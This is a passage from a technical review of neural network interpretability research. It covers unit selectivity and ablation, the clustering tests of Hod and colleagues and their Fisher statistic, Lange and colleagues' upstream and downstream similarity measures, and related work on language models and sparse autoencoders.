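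A cluster that processes the left digit in the two-digit task could have a high visualization score, but its entropy should also be high because the optimized image contains no useful information about the right digit.

### Selectivity and importance in single units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond selectively to one class, such as trucks, matter more to an image classifier than less selective units. In three classifiers, they ablated one unit at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

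They ablated units by setting them to zero. Replacing activity with its average did less damage than zeroing in the truck example above, but significantly more in their CIFAR-10 networks, so the better replacement evidently depends on the network.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They agreed that removing one unit does little damage on average, but found that selectivity predicted damage to specific classes reasonably well. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes that relationship as significant but fairly weak, with a unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy drop in any class correlated at about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

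In their account of the debate, Leavitt and Morcos (2020, *Selectivity considered harmful*) point out that the class most affected by removing a unit is not always the unit's preferred class. They also describe work by Amjad and colleagues, who got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when removing single units but found signs that selectivity helps when removing many together. Redundancy among units could explain the difference.

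Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by changing how much selectivity a network learns in the first place. They trained image classifiers to minimize

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet, an α of −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. In a CIFAR-10 network, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and nearly to zero at a cost of about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried.

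Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had spread selectivity over combinations of units instead of removing it. They searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. A group of units in those layers could still separate the classes even when no single unit did, so low selectivity in single units doesn't rule out a cluster that specializes on a label.

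*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand how networks function. The training experiments don't quite establish this, because they show only that a network can learn to do without selective units. A network that has learned to use such units may still depend on them. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity only for classes. A unit that responds to wheels or vertical edges may be unselective by their index and still have a clear function.

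### Later evidence from language models

Researchers have since asked the same question about language models, often with a "localizer" borrowed from brain imaging. They show the model two kinds of text that differ in one respect, pick the units whose activity differs most between the two, and ablate them. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used this method to find units whose removal impaired performance on language tasks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated the 1 percent of units that responded most to particular grammatical phenomena. Performance on grammar fell by 7.61 percent on average across seven models, compared with 1.68 percent when they ablated random units.

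The method has done worse with reasoning. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) looked for units involved in mathematics and in reasoning about other people's beliefs, in 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. Ablating the most responsive 1 percent of units hurt performance no more than ablating random units. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most damage. The units that responded to mathematics also mattered more for questions about beliefs than those that responded to beliefs. One reason may be the narrow choice of texts, since the localizer for beliefs compared only ten stories with ten others.

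Choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the answer has given clearer results. In the study of six large models described earlier, Han and colleagues multiplied the change in each neuron's activity between two versions of a problem by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron. They then ablated the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task and tested the model on the others. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in different domains. Testing on other tasks matters because neurons chosen for their effect on one task would be expected to affect that task.

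The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole contrast to how they chose the neurons. But *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares the two approaches directly, on neurons that favor Chinese or English. Ablating Chinese neurons chosen by their estimated effects hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested. Ranking neurons by activity instead changed which language showed selectivity, how clearly, and sometimes in which direction. The paper's explanation is that a neuron can be very active for a language without the model relying on it.

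Selectivity may also predict the effect of ablation less well in larger models. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), ablating neurons that distinguished between two senses of a word changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as ablating matched groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing neurons selective for the doer of an action made the two smaller models worse at identifying the doer but made the two larger ones better, by 14.4 percent in one case.

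The effects of single neurons may be too small to measure reliably. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ranked neurons in a small reasoning model by how much ablating them raised the loss on the model's written reasoning, then repeated the ranking on different problems. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.059 for single neurons, compared with 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. In 90 percent of cases, the sum of the single-neuron effects had the opposite sign from the effect of removing the whole group. Mishra attributes this to effects that cancel, but the typical single-neuron effect was below the smallest change the method could reliably detect, so measurement error may have contributed.

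Groups can also show a function more clearly than the same number of individually chosen neurons. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reports that disturbing the 3 percent of neuron groups most specialized in a function brought performance close to random guessing. Disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons reduced performance less.

### How Hod and colleagues compared clusters with random groups

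Hod and colleagues applied tools designed for single units to clusters of units, in networks of three sizes. The smallest, trained on MNIST, were fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels. The middle size, trained on CIFAR-10, was a version of VGG, a common convolutional design, with 13 convolutional layers. They trained five copies of each of these networks. The largest were VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18 networks already trained on ImageNet.

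They clustered each network in four ways, combining two choices. They linked units by either their weights or their correlated activity, and they clustered either the whole network at once or each layer separately, using its connections to the neighboring layers. For the whole-network method, they used 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks, then split each cluster by layer. For the layer-by-layer method, they gave each layer as many clusters as the whole-network method had produced there, to make the comparison fair.

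They then compared each cluster with its 19 random groups, excluding clusters that contained a single unit or filled a whole layer. Controlling for the layer matters because Morcos and colleagues had found that later layers contained more selective units, while ablations in earlier layers did more damage. Comparing units from all depths would mix these two trends.

### The Fisher statistic

A cluster and its 19 random groups give 20 values. If the cluster has rank i, where 1 is the most important or most coherent, Hod and colleagues assign it the percentile p = (i − 0.5)/20. The percentiles run from 0.025 for the first rank to 0.975 for the last. For a network with n clusters, the Fisher statistic is

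F = −(1/n) Σ ln p

A cluster that ranks first contributes −ln 0.025 = 3.69 to the sum, one that ranks tenth contributes 0.74, and one that ranks last contributes 0.03.

If the clustering rule were no better than chance, each cluster would be equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The expected value of F would then be the average contribution over all the ranks:

−(1/20) × (ln 0.025 + ln 0.075 + ln 0.125 + … + ln 0.975) = 0.983

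This is where Hod and colleagues' reference value of 0.98 comes from. With infinitely many random groups, the percentile could take any value between 0 and 1, and the average would be exactly 1. The average is slightly lower here mainly because no percentile can be smaller than 0.025.

To test significance, they used the fact that 2n × F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom when the percentiles are independent and uniform. The mean of that distribution corresponds to F = 1, which makes the test slightly conservative. They combined the results from the five copies of each network and corrected for the number of tests.

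The logarithm gives by far the most weight to clusters near the top. If half of the clusters ranked first and the other half ranked last, F would be 1.86, almost twice the chance value of 0.98, even though half of the clusters did worse than every random group. F exceeds 0.98 as long as about 27 percent of the clusters rank first, even if all the others rank last. A high F therefore shows that unusually many clusters rank near the top, but it is weak evidence about the typical cluster.

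### The effect measure

Hod and colleagues used a second number to describe the typical cluster. If x is a cluster's value on some measure, such as its accuracy drop, and μ is the mean of its 19 random groups, then the effect measure is the average over all clusters of

2x ÷ (x + μ)

The result can't exceed 2. It is 0 for a cluster whose removal has no effect, 1 for one whose value equals the random mean, and 1.33 for one whose value is twice the random mean.

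When a clustering rule finds some outstanding clusters and many poor ones, the Fisher statistic is high but the effect measure is below 1. Hod and colleagues count this as a positive result, because the rule has still found some specialized clusters. The two measures can also disagree because ranks don't depend on how far apart the values are. A few random groups with very large values can raise μ well above most clusters' values without changing those clusters' ranks by much.

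For the same reason, clusters that are no different from random groups can have an average effect measure below 1. Suppose nine out of ten random groups lower accuracy by 1 point and the tenth lowers it by 11, for a mean of 2. Clusters with this distribution would score 0.67 nine times out of ten and 1.69 otherwise, for an average of 0.77. An effect measure somewhat below 1 is therefore weak evidence that clusters are worse than random groups, but a value above 1 is fairly strong evidence that they are better. For output entropy, where low values indicate coherence, the bias makes clusters look more coherent than they are.

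### Coherent about inputs, but not about labels

The table shows results for clusters formed from the whole network at once. Each cell gives the Fisher statistic, followed by the effect measure.

| Network and links | Accuracy drop | Visualization score | Class-wise range | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully connected, MNIST, weights** | 2.13 / 1.123 | 1.32 / 1.003 | 0.91 / 0.701 | 0.92 / 1.105 |
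| **VGG, CIFAR-10, weights** | 1.50 / 0.682 | 1.46 / 0.871 | 2.12 / 0.407 | 0.99 / 1.124 |
| **VGG, CIFAR-10, activity** | 1.40 / 0.926 | 2.34 / 1.327 | 0.97 / 0.679 | 1.08 / 0.950 |
| **VGG-16, ImageNet, weights** | 2.54 / 1.205 | 1.72 / 1.043 | 0.49 / 0.790 | 1.19 / 0.998 |

Across the networks and clustering methods, the Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases for accuracy drop and in 15 of 20 for visualization score. It was significant in only 2 of 20 cases for class-wise range and in at most 4 of 20 for output entropy. Hod and colleagues concluded that the clusters tended to perform coherent subtasks, but not subtasks specific to a class. This is plausible for image classifiers, because a feature such as fur or a wheel helps identify several classes.

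The contrast is sharpest in VGG-16. The effect measure for accuracy drop is 1.205, meaning that removing a cluster does about 50 percent more damage than removing a random group. For visualization score it is 1.043, meaning a score about 9 percent higher. Yet the Fisher statistic for class-wise range is 0.49, about half the chance value. Removing the clusters did more damage but spread it more evenly over the classes, so weak ablations can't explain the narrow range. Hod and colleagues don't say why the clusters were less class-specific than random groups. Heavy damage may be part of the reason, since a network that fails on nearly every class can have a narrower range than one that fails on half of them.

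VGG on CIFAR-10 shows the opposite pattern. When Hod and colleagues clustered it by weights, the class-wise range had a Fisher statistic of 2.12 but an effect measure of only 0.407. A mixture of clusters that rank first and clusters that rank last can't fully explain this. About 57 percent of the clusters in such a mixture would have to rank first to reach 2.12. Each of those would have a range at least as large as the random mean and would contribute at least 1 to the average, so the effect measure would be at least 0.57. The ranges of the random groups must therefore have been very uneven, with a few large and many small, so that clusters could rank well while staying far below the mean.

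The disagreement appeared with 8 clusters as well as 16. With 8, the Fisher statistic was 1.94 and the effect measure was 0.270. But it almost vanished in networks trained without dropout or weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. In those networks, the two numbers were 1.13 and 0.995. Weight decay may have left many channels with almost no influence, so removing most groups changed nothing. Whatever the cause, 2.12 is not good evidence that the typical cluster in this network served particular labels.

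The evidence for coherence with respect to inputs also has an exception in the small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, where none of the four clustering methods gave a significant visualization score and clusters based on activity had effect measures of about 0.93. Filan's (2024) dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, which includes this study, adds that not all of the groups found were important and coherent.

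Hod and colleagues saw no clear overall difference between clustering by weights and clustering by activity. But on CIFAR-10, clustering by activity did much better on the visualization score, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for weights. This advantage comes partly from the method itself, because clustering by activity groups units whose weighted sums rise and fall together, or in opposite directions, and the visualization score measures how far one image can move those same sums. The results for weight-based clusters are more informative because the clustering used no images. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, those clusters had Fisher statistics between 1.72 and 2.23 for the visualization score.

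### Other ways to get a high score

These measures don't identify what a cluster does. A high visualization score shows that one image can affect many of the cluster's units, but a person still has to work out which feature those units share and what the network uses it for. Hod and colleagues therefore recommend using their method to screen for clusters that deserve closer study.

A cluster can also beat random groups because its units have large weights. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Filan had to correct for this kind of rescaling when designing a penalty to make networks more clusterable. The rescaling also doubles the unit's contribution to the visualization score, even though the unit's function stays the same. A clustering rule that happened to group units with large weights would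 therefore produce clusters with high scores, even if the units shared no feature.

A similar objection applies to importance. If a rule sorts a layer into clusters of strong units and clusters of weak units, removing a strong cluster would do more damage than removing a random mixture, and removing a weak one would do less. Many clusters would then rank near the top and many near the bottom, which is enough for a high Fisher statistic. Random groups with similar weights or activity would again be a fairer control.

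Untrained networks would be another useful control. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) reports relatively small differences in neuron importance between trained models and models with random weights, and suggests some of the structure may exist before training.

Near-duplicate units are also a problem because they pass both kinds of test. They look coherent because one image excites all of them, and they look important because removing the cluster removes every copy. If a layer of 16 units contains four copies of a truck detector, a random group of four has only a 1 in 1,820 chance of including them all, and any remaining copy can still detect trucks.

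Hod and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that duplicates explain all of their results. Clustering by activity should find duplicates better than clustering by weights, but it didn't reliably produce higher scores, except for the visualization scores on CIFAR-10. Hod and colleagues also found several higher scores in networks trained without dropout and weight decay, which should contain fewer duplicates. This makes duplication a less likely explanation for the clusters' importance, but doesn't rule it out as an explanation for their coherence about inputs.

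Units that share a subtask can look incoherent. For example, a cluster might read the left digit using ten units, each active only for its own digit. If all digits are equally common, the correlation between any two units is −1/9, and its square is about 0.01. Ten copies of the unit for the digit 3 would have a squared correlation of 1, even though they could do no more together than one could alone.

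## Grouping units by their inputs or by their effects on the output

Units that respond to the same inputs can have different effects on the output. Two units that detect wheels may support different labels, while a unit that detects wheels and one that detects headlights may both raise the score for "truck". *Clustering units in neural networks*, by Lange, Rolnick and Kording, examines this difference. It calls two units similar upstream if they respond to inputs in the same way, and similar downstream if changing either one has the same effect on the output or the loss.

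### Four measures of similarity

Each measure uses K images to compute a score S(i, j) for every pair of units i and j in a layer. In the formulas, hᵢ is unit i's activation on image k, and vertical bars denote absolute value.

Covariance is an upstream measure:

S(i, j) = |Σₖ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| ÷ (K − 1)

Here h̄ᵢ is unit i's average activation over all the images. The score is high if the two units' activations tend to rise above their averages on the same images, or if one tends to rise when the other falls.

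Input sensitivity is also upstream:

S(i, j) = |Σₖ Σₘ (∂hᵢ/∂xₘ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₘ)| ÷ K

The derivative ∂hᵢ/∂xₘ is the rate at which unit i's activation changes as pixel m gets brighter, so the input-sensitivity score is high if the same pixels affect both units. This score can differ from covariance. If two neighboring pixels are almost always bright or dark together, a unit that depends only on one and a unit that depends only on the other have a high covariance but a score of zero.

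Output sensitivity is a downstream measure:

S(i, j) = |Σₖ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)| ÷ K

Here yₒ is a logit, the network's raw score for label o before it converts the scores to probabilities. Two units are similar if a small change in either one affects the same logits.

The loss Hessian, a table of second derivatives, is also downstream:

S(i, j) = |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| ÷ K

The first derivative of the loss L measures how much a small change in unit i helps or hurts. The second derivative measures how much that effect depends on unit j. Lange and colleagues took this idea from Lipson, who argued that a part has a localized function if the system's dependence on it doesn't itself depend on other parts.

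All four formulas average over the images before taking the absolute value. The output-sensitivity score for two units can therefore be zero if they push the logits in the same direction on half the images and in opposite directions on the other half.

Each measure also has a normalized variant:

Ŝ(i, j) = S(i, j) ÷ √(S(i, i) × S(j, j))

The denominator has a very small minimum value to prevent division by zero. Normalized covariance is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Normalizing also removes the effect of the rescaling described in the previous section. If two units' activity doubles and their outgoing weights halve, their covariance becomes four times as large and their output sensitivity falls to a quarter, but neither normalized score changes. Lange and colleagues also kept the unnormalized versions because other researchers had argued that the directions in which activity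 varies most also matter most for learning. With normalized and unnormalized versions of four measures, there are eight ways to compare units.

### A network with two correct groupings

In this example, two inputs, a and b, vary independently with a variance of 1. Units 1 and 2 copy a, and units 3 and 4 copy b. The network has two outputs:

p = h₁ + h₃ = a + b

q = h₂ − h₄ = a − b

Covariance and input sensitivity both give this upstream table:

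| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unit 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unit 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Unit 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The upstream clusters are {1, 2}, whose units read a, and {3, 4}, whose units read b. Output sensitivity instead groups units 1 and 3, which change only p, and units 2 and 4, which change only q. Unit 2 raises q and unit 4 lowers it, but they count as similar because sensitivity is measured as an absolute value.

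| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Unit 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unit 3** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Unit 4** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The downstream clusters are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The Hessian gives the same table if the loss is half the squared error of the two outputs. Normalizing changes neither table, because every diagonal entry is already 1.

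Both groupings are correct. Ablating units 1 and 2 removes the network's information about a, so both outputs are wrong. Ablating units 1 and 3 makes p always zero but doesn't affect q. A search for clusters that serve a single output would find only units 1 and 3, while a search for clusters that read a single input would find only units 1 and 2.

The modularity score Q shows how much the two groupings differ. On the upstream table, ignoring the diagonal, the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4} have a Q of 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups. The downstream clusters have a Q of −0.5 on the same table, because no units in the same cluster are similar there. If we add the two tables, both groupings have a Q of 0, so a measure that mixes upstream and downstream similarity could miss two clear structures. Some earlier work by Watanabe and colleagues mixed them by comparing units on their incoming and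 outgoing weights together.

The Hessian also depends on the choice of loss. Suppose p and q are the logits for two labels, and the loss is cross-entropy, which is standard for classification. The loss then depends only on the difference between p and q. All four units change that difference by the same amount, so they are equally similar under the Hessian, although output sensitivity still separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}. The effect is milder with ten labels. If the network assigns equal probability to all ten, two units that drive different labels with equal strength have a normalized Hessian similarity of 1/9.

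### The MNIST experiment

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks differed in their regularization, which is meant to keep a network from fitting its training images too closely. Some had an L2 penalty (weight decay) on the squares of the weights, some had an L1 penalty on their absolute values, and some used dropout with probabilities from 5 to 70 percent. Lange and colleagues trained nine networks at each of 30 settings, then discarded 21 networks with test accuracy below 80 percent, which left 249. They used 500 untrained networks as a reference.

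For each layer, they computed all eight similarity tables on test images and searched for the clustering with the highest Q. The search first split the units with a spectral method, then repeatedly moved randomly chosen units between clusters to look for a higher Q. It also determined the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six for 64 units. Untrained networks had about as many clusters as trained ones, so finding several clusters in a layer is not evidence that training created them.

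To compare two groupings of the same layer, they used element similarity, which is near 0 when the groupings are unrelated and rises toward 1 as one better predicts the other. But two very different groupings can have almost the same Q, so a low element similarity could mean only that the search had found one of several good groupings. For the published version, they added a test of "transferability", which involves scoring the clusters from each similarity table on the other and averaging the two values of Q. In the four-unit example, transferability between the upstream and downstream tables is −0.5.

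The published version also added networks with 256 units per layer, networks with five hidden layers, and 100 untrained networks of each design. Lange and colleagues made four predictions before running the experiments, and all four were wrong to some degree.

| Prediction | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout lowers Q | It spreads each function over many units | It raised Q more than either penalty |
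| An L2 penalty barely affects Q | Rotating the weights leaves the penalty unchanged but can change the clusters | It raised Q |
| An L1 penalty raises Q | It removes connections between subnetworks | The effect was surprisingly weak |
| All the measures broadly agree | They all describe the function of units | Upstream and downstream clusters differed |

The L1 prediction had somewhat more support in the wider networks, where a stronger penalty seemed to raise Q on the downstream measures. This effect was fragile, since increasing the penalty slightly further made the networks much less accurate. In the original networks, the L1 and L2 penalties left similar numbers of weights near zero, which may explain why they had similar effects on Q.

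### Agreement within each family but not between them

Clusters from the two upstream measures mostly agreed, as did clusters from the two downstream measures, but agreement between upstream and downstream clusters was low. The pattern held in the wider and deeper networks, and the transferability test broadly confirmed it, so the disagreement doesn't come only from having several equally good groupings. Normalization usually made little difference to the clusters.

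Much of the agreement between the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, while the upstream measures agreed only after training. The two kinds of agreement therefore can't be interpreted in the same way.

Part of this follows from the formulas. In the last hidden layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the units' activations, so ∂yₒ/∂hᵢ is the weight from unit i to label o. Output sensitivity there depends only on the units' outgoing weights, not on the images. With cross-entropy, the Hessian uses the same weights, adjusted for the network's uncertainty about the labels. An untrained network gives all ten labels similar probabilities, which makes the two downstream tables nearly proportional. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned separate functions.

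The upstream measures have less in common before training. Some pixels at the edge are black in every MNIST image. An untrained unit has random weights on those pixels, which affect its input sensitivity but not its covariance with other units. Weight decay shrinks these weights, and training does not counteract it because they don't affect the output for any image. This may be why Lange and colleagues found little agreement between the upstream measures at low levels of regularization and strong agreement at high levels.

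Before training, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are random and independent, so there is no reason for its upstream and downstream clusters to match. Training could have aligned them, for example by connecting all the units that detect one shape to the same label, but it raised the agreement only slightly. The remaining mismatch is therefore better described as one that training failed to remove than as one it created.

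If researchers group units by their activity and find that a group responds to wheels, they have evidence that the group specializes on an input feature, but they don't yet know whether the network uses those units mainly for trucks. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, described in the previous section, found clusters that were coherent in the inputs they responded to but not specific to a class. The four-unit example shows how both findings can be true.

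Studies of language models often name a group of neurons by the inputs that activate it. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a language model into 10, 15 or 20 modules and had language models summarize the texts that activated each one most. With 10 modules, one was labeled "Algorithmic Programming". With 20, this split into narrower modules, including one for analyzing and debugging code. These labels describe the texts that activate a module, so showing that the model needs the module to write code would require an ablation.

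Upstream groups can also reflect similarities between the inputs. Han and colleagues found clusters among 46 tasks and tested whether similar prompts could explain them. They replaced the table of shared neurons with four tables of prompt similarity, including one based on the model's own representations of individual words, and concluded that similar prompts did not explain the clusters. The same control would be useful for image classifiers, where units may cluster because many of the test images look alike.

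### Dropout and near-copies

Dropout raised Q most on the upstream measures. Q can rise because a layer divides into more clusters or because the contrast between similarities within and between clusters grows. The number of clusters barely changed, so Lange and colleagues concluded that the contrast had grown, and that dropout had made the units in each cluster behave like near-copies of one another. This makes sense, since a copy can supply the missing information when dropout silences a unit.

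Q can rise when units become copies of each other, even if the groups are no more separate than before. Suppose a layer contains two pairs of units, with a similarity of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between units from different pairs. Dividing the layer into these pairs gives a Q of 0.10. If the units in each pair become perfect copies of each other, the similarity within pairs rises to 1 and Q rises to 0.21, although the similarity between pairs is still 0.2.

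However, Q would also rise to 0.21 if the similarity within pairs stayed at 0.6 and the similarity between pairs fell to 0.12, and then the pairs really would have become more distinct. A higher Q with the same number of clusters can therefore result from redundancy or from a better division of labor, and distinguishing them requires other evidence.

Two other studies support the redundancy explanation. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) measured redundancy directly, as information that remains available in other units when one is off. Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers of networks trained on two kinds of logic task. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) trained two-layer networks to imitate a network with a single hidden unit and ten inputs. The incoming weights of all the hidden units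 pointed in only two directions when the networks were trained with dropout, but not when they were trained without it.

The same paper measures this with the effective ratio. This is the smallest number of directions needed to match every unit's incoming weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95, divided by the number of units. A layer of 64 units whose incoming weights point in only 8 directions has an effective ratio of 0.125. Reporting this ratio for each cluster along with Q would show whether a high score comes from copies.

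The effective ratio would be useful even for networks trained without dropout, because units can converge in ordinary training. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) explains that units in the same layer follow the same equations as they learn, so if those equations have fewer stable end points than there are units, many units will move toward the same one.

The effect of dropout also depends on a network's size. In the wider networks that Lange and colleagues trained, dropout still raised Q, but its advantage over the two penalties was much smaller. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a different measure, the estimated number of features that a layer represents. In small networks trained on several parity tasks at once, dropout reduced this number by up to 50 percent, most sharply in narrow ones. The paper suggests that copies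 of features use up capacity, which leaves room for fewer distinct features. If so, dropout could make a layer look more modular while reducing the number of different features it represents.

The joint ablations described earlier can also help distinguish copies from cooperating units. If deleting half of a cluster does almost no damage but deleting all of it does a lot, its units can probably replace one another.

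### What Q assumes about chance

Lange and colleagues doubted that the chance level in Q, which comes from the study of networks of connections, suits similarities between units. Q estimates the expected similarity of two units from each unit's total similarity to all the others. This is reasonable for friendships, since two people with many friends are more likely to know each other. But if two units' activities are independent, their expected correlation is zero, no matter how strongly each correlates with other units.

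*Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) derives the resulting bias for groups that are perfectly correlated inside and uncorrelated with each other. The expected correlation between two members of a group with n members is n² divided by the sum of the squared sizes of all the groups. If 64 units form groups of 40, 20 and 4, this sum is 2,016. The expected correlation is therefore 1,600/2,016 = 0.79 inside the largest group and only 16/2,016 = 0.008 inside the smallest, although the true correlation is 1 in both. As a result, a pair in the largest group adds much less to Q than a pair in the smallest. If the groups are equal in size, the expected correlation is the same for every pair, and the bias doesn't affect which grouping has the highest Q.

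If unit A correlates very strongly with B, and B with C, then A and C must also correlate, whereas two people with a mutual friend need not be friends. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) notes that correlation networks built from purely random data are therefore more tightly clustered than the usual chance model predicts. The choice of chance model can also determine whether any groups are significant. In *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018), the highest Q was not significant for any of five real datasets under one chance model, while under two others, even tables meant to represent chance had significant groups.

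These objections cast more doubt on the clusters than on the effect of dropout. Lange and colleagues used the same chance model for trained and untrained networks, so that model can't easily explain why Q rose steadily with dropout. But it could have influenced which units were grouped together. Maximizing Q is also known to miss groups below a certain size, which may be one reason the search rarely found more than six clusters.

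The use of MNIST is a further limitation, because recognizing a single digit has no obvious division into subtasks. Lange and colleagues were unsure whether the task has a meaningful modular solution, and thought that upstream and downstream clusters might match better in larger models or on more structured tasks.

*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* gives an example of such a match in recurrent networks trained to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals, Lorenz and Rössler. With the penalty on information shared between groups, the correlations between units had a modularity score of 0.375. This upstream result is close to what the networks were trained for. The downstream result is more informative because the penalty applied only to the information the groups shared. In the network shown in detail, one group had strong output weights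 mainly to the Rössler signal and the other mainly to the Lorenz signal.

### Later comparisons in larger models

More recent studies compare units' responses to inputs with their effects on the output in much larger networks, but they use different measures and usually don't study clusters. Several use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers often find these features easier to interpret than neurons.

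In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored 6,800 randomly chosen features from two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that its output weights most promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly activated the feature while the model read a neutral phrase and measured how much more likely the listed tokens became.

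Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. When Arad and colleagues used features to steer the model's writing toward a concept, their measure of success roughly doubled if they kept only features with high output scores.

The input score depends partly on a feature's effects, so this only partly matches the upstream and downstream split. The score is high only if a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. A feature that responds to "the capital of France is" and promotes "Paris" would have a low input score, however consistent its responses were. The two scores should rarely both be high, because a language model predicts the next token, which usually differs from the current one. The result is stronger evidence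 that a feature's responses poorly predict its effects than that features have only one of the two roles.

A unit's effect can also change from one input to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few features had one consistent effect. The effects of features involved in recalling which country a city is in more often varied in a few regular ways, while those of features involved in copying or rule-following were mostly scattered. One would expect this of copying, because the word to be copied is different each time.

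Output sensitivity could still put two copying units in the same cluster. It compares their effects on each input before averaging, so the units only need to push the same logit as each other on each input, and that logit can change between inputs. The units in a downstream cluster may therefore share an operation without specializing in any particular label, and the cluster's class-wise range could be close to zero.

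The effect of a group also depends on which output one measures. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) changed the background texture of images and measured how this affected two comparisons between classes in a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. Weakening the response of one fixed group of 384 units made the background matter more in one comparison and less in the other. Weakening a second group had the opposite effect. The changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 of a logit, but Shu measured them on images that had not been used to select the groups. Output sensitivity as Lange and colleagues define it adds up the effects on all the logits, so it would hide this kind of difference unless it were computed separately for each label.

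In some networks, units' responses do predict their effects on the output. Saha and colleagues assigned units in recurrent networks to two tasks by how much their activity varied during each. In networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, 74 percent of the units had activity that varied clearly more during one task, and ablating the two groups gave a dissociation score of 0.59. In the tanh networks described earlier, where the same method found no dissociation, only 30 percent of the units showed such a difference. Both kinds of network learned the same tasks, so whether upstream groups also work as downstream groups can depend on the units' activation function.

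Groups formed from activity have also had causal effects in language models. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped sparse autoencoder features that were active together and found components for concepts, such as China, and for relations between concepts. Most of the country components began in the first layer, while the relation components were concentrated in later layers. Ablating parts of these components changed the model's output, which shows that an upstream group can affect the output. This is compatible with Lange and colleagues' result, which concerns whether the members of a group have the same effect as one another, because ablating a whole component doesn't test that.

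Effects can also become more concentrated without individual neurons representing concepts more clearly. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) arranged units on a grid and encouraged nearby units to be related. A measure of how sufficient 16 selected units were for a class rose from 1.68 to 2.79, but neurons were no more likely to respond to a single concept. The measure rose in all three training runs, although a test on the three averages gave a p-value of 0.082. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.0001, but that test treats each of 20 classes in each run as a separate observation, and classes from the same network are not independent.

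## Learning a mask that isolates the weights a subtask needs

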